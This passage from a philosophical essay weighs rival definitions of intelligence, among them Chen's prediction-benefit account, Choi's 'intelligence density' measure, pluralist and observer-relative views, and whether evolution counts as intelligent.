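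He concludes that his definition is the most satisfactory because it is only slightly less simple and does better on the other three criteria. But he scored the definitions himself, didn't say how to weight the criteria, and was stricter with the other definitions than with his own. For example, he objects to the problem-solving definition because someone inside a powerful robot could solve more problems without being more intelligent. That person would also benefit more from the same predictions, so the objection applies equally to his own definition.

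"Benefit" also seems no more exact than "complex". Chen admits that whether an animal is intelligent to lick its wound depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps. He replies that our everyday idea of intelligence is partly subjective too, but he then defends the definition's similarity to ordinary use by giving up some of its exactness. The simulated worlds he recommends come from research on problem-solving and would suit the problem-solving definition just as well, so they don't show that his definition is more fruitful.

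Chen also concludes that today's widely used commercial AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack some of the abilities his definition requires. He says we therefore can't yet measure their intelligence, although he wanted the definition so that he could compare them with people.

### How the criteria conflict over evolution

Ordinary use is a reason to exclude evolution, since few people would call it intelligent. Fruitfulness may be a reason to include it, because the idea that lineages learn led researchers to look for over-fitting in simulated insects and led Frank to predict that yeast generalises better than bacteria. Simplicity is also a reason to include it, since Wang has to add a restriction to exclude it.

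The example of fish shows that a concept's fruitfulness can outweigh ordinary use, but zoologists gained by narrowing their concept. Counting evolution as intelligent would broaden "intelligence", and the things it covered might have less in common. Biologists can also use results from machine learning by saying that lineages learn, without calling them intelligent. A better reason to include evolution would be a law that held for lineages, animals and machines and didn't follow from what we already say about learning.

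How fruitful a concept is also depends on what we want it for. A teacher deciding which children need extra help gains nothing from a definition of intelligence that covers evolution. According to De Benedetto (2023), Carnap told a critic that exactness is relative too. A definition might therefore be good for biologists and bad for teachers, unless both are trying to describe a single property.

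### The case for one real property

Some vague concepts have one natural exact counterpart. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the example of an effective procedure, roughly a method that someone could carry out mechanically. Alan Turing defined it in terms of what a simple imaginary machine could compute. Other mathematicians proposed definitions that looked different but covered exactly the same calculations, which was good evidence that they had all captured a real concept. But the paper also reports that it has been hard to find an equally convincing definition of a feasible procedure, one that we could carry out in practice.

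A realist about intelligence hopes that it will turn out like effective procedures. The best evidence for this is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chen cites an analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and solving complex problems, which means that differences in one account for only about 18% of the differences in the other. This pattern may not extend beyond people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "linear model" for the assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. Narrow systems like Deep Blue are hard to place on such a scale.

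Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure for any physical system, and claims that it doesn't depend on the observer:

intelligence density = log₂ *N* / *C*.

*N* is the number of different outputs the system can give to different inputs, counting only outputs that we couldn't work out from one another. *C* is the length in bits of a full description of the system.

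Choi compares two ways of multiplying. A table of 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries. Choi estimates 7 bits for each, or 70,000 bits in total, which gives the table a density of about 0.0002. The usual school method needs only a small table and some rules for carrying, which together take up about 800 bits. Its density is about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. For Choi, a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain gets larger, while its description stays the same length.

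He considers the objection that he has merely redefined intelligence without showing that machines have it. He replies that this presupposes a "real" intelligence that his definition misses, although nobody agrees on what that is. He says that his measure captures intelligence if it is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists whether or not we name it, and that otherwise the measure still describes a real quantity that helps to explain things.

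The last point is good, because the difference between the table and the school method is real whatever we call it. But Choi only asserts that his measure would capture a natural kind. A critic can also make the objection without assuming a hidden "real" intelligence, by saying that the new concept is too far from the old one. Choi puts the description of a human brain at about 10^14 bits, so the brain's density for multiplication is more than a hundred billion times lower than that of the school method. He regards this as a consequence of being able to do many things, and says that what counts is whether density keeps growing. But a page of arithmetic rules and a mathematician both meet that standard.

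### The case for several properties

Carnap's work on probability is a precedent for no longer looking for a single property behind a word. He noticed that scholars who criticised each other's definitions were often defining different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a historian says that a letter is probably a forgery. Others meant how often something happens in the long run, as when an insurer says that one house in a hundred floods each year. Carnap called these probability₁ and probability₂, and argued that no broader concept covers both. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* concludes that explication should clarify a word's different uses rather than look for its one true meaning.

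A pluralist would treat intelligence the same way. Wang says the existing definitions are incompatible but each has its own value. We could then stop arguing about whether the ready-made board-game player is intelligent and say that it has great skill but no ability to acquire more. Even Choi ends up with two concepts. He says his own measure is about knowing, which concerns what a fixed system can do in one domain. He thinks Legg and Hutter's measure is about understanding, which involves finding or adapting a method for each new environment.

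Chen accepts that researchers may use one word for two concepts, as they already do with "complexity", but warns that doing so causes misunderstandings. Separate names would avoid this, but they could also hide how the properties are related, which is a more serious worry. If abstraction is what makes people efficient at so many tasks, listing "abstraction" and "efficiency" separately leaves out the most interesting fact about them. But a pluralist can accept that abstraction causes efficiency, and stating that claim requires a name for each.

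### The case for a label that depends on the observer

In *What is intelligent life?*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence is a label people attach to a mixture of traits that helped our ancestors survive. Our ancestors benefited from noticing who could deal with a leopard, whether by making a pointed stick or by organising the neighbours. So we evolved to pay attention when somebody solves a problem in an unexpected way, and we call what surprises us intelligent.

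Desmond and Haslam's account explains some odd features of how we use the word "intelligence". People find a Californian ground squirrel clever when it chews discarded rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur, which disguises its scent, but stupid when it freezes in front of a car. According to Desmond and Haslam, both are fixed habits that usually keep squirrels alive. Their account also explains why people stopped regarding chess as a mark of intelligence once computers played it reliably, since the computers' success was no longer a surprise. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* adds that researchers often test animals on tasks that suit human strengths.

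But surprise doesn't seem to be what we mean by intelligence. If a colleague solves every problem you bring her, you soon stop being surprised, but you don't conclude that she has become less intelligent. Desmond and Haslam could reply that she still does better than we would expect of most people. They would then be measuring intelligence against a human standard, which is more plausible but no longer depends on whether anyone is surprised.

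They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which exists only for someone standing in the right place. The comparison is apt, but it limits their conclusion, because physics can predict what an observer in any given place will see. They also describe jumping spiders that plan a route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. They point out that our surprise at this reflects our expectations and doesn't change what the spiders had been doing all along. Whether the spiders plan is therefore a matter of fact, even if we decide whether to call that planning intelligence.

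Fields and Levin accept a more moderate version of this view, since they let the observer choose how to describe a problem space but judge the description by its usefulness. Two observers could describe a flatworm differently, and an experiment could still show that one description was more useful.

### Questions that don't depend on the word

Describing a case without the word "intelligent" can show whether a disagreement is about facts. Suppose two biologists agree about how a lineage's genes are connected, which new bodies it tends to produce, and how well those bodies would do in a new environment. If one calls the lineage intelligent and the other doesn't, they disagree only about the word. But if they make different predictions about which bodies it will produce in a new environment, they disagree about a fact, and could test it by moving the lineage there.

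Whether a system has a reusable rule or a store of answers is also a factual question. Choi suggests choosing a problem too large for the system to have stored the answer, then checking whether it gets from each step to the next by a short, regular rule. For example, someone who knows the multiplication table up to 10 × 10 and the rules for carrying can work out 743 × 862 on paper, but someone who has memorised only the products up to 100 × 100 can't. The test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an answer should take. Choi would check afterwards whether each step followed from the ones before and whether the model stopped at a sensible point.

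We can ask how much of a market's success remains when simple programs replace its traders, or how much practice a machine needed to master a game. Block, Chollet, and Legg and Hutter could agree on the answers and still disagree about what to call intelligent.

The word "abstraction" could cause the same kind of trouble. People may disagree about whether the rule "keep the red shape" in a coloured grid is an abstraction or a shortcut. They can avoid the argument by asking how many new cases the rule gets right.
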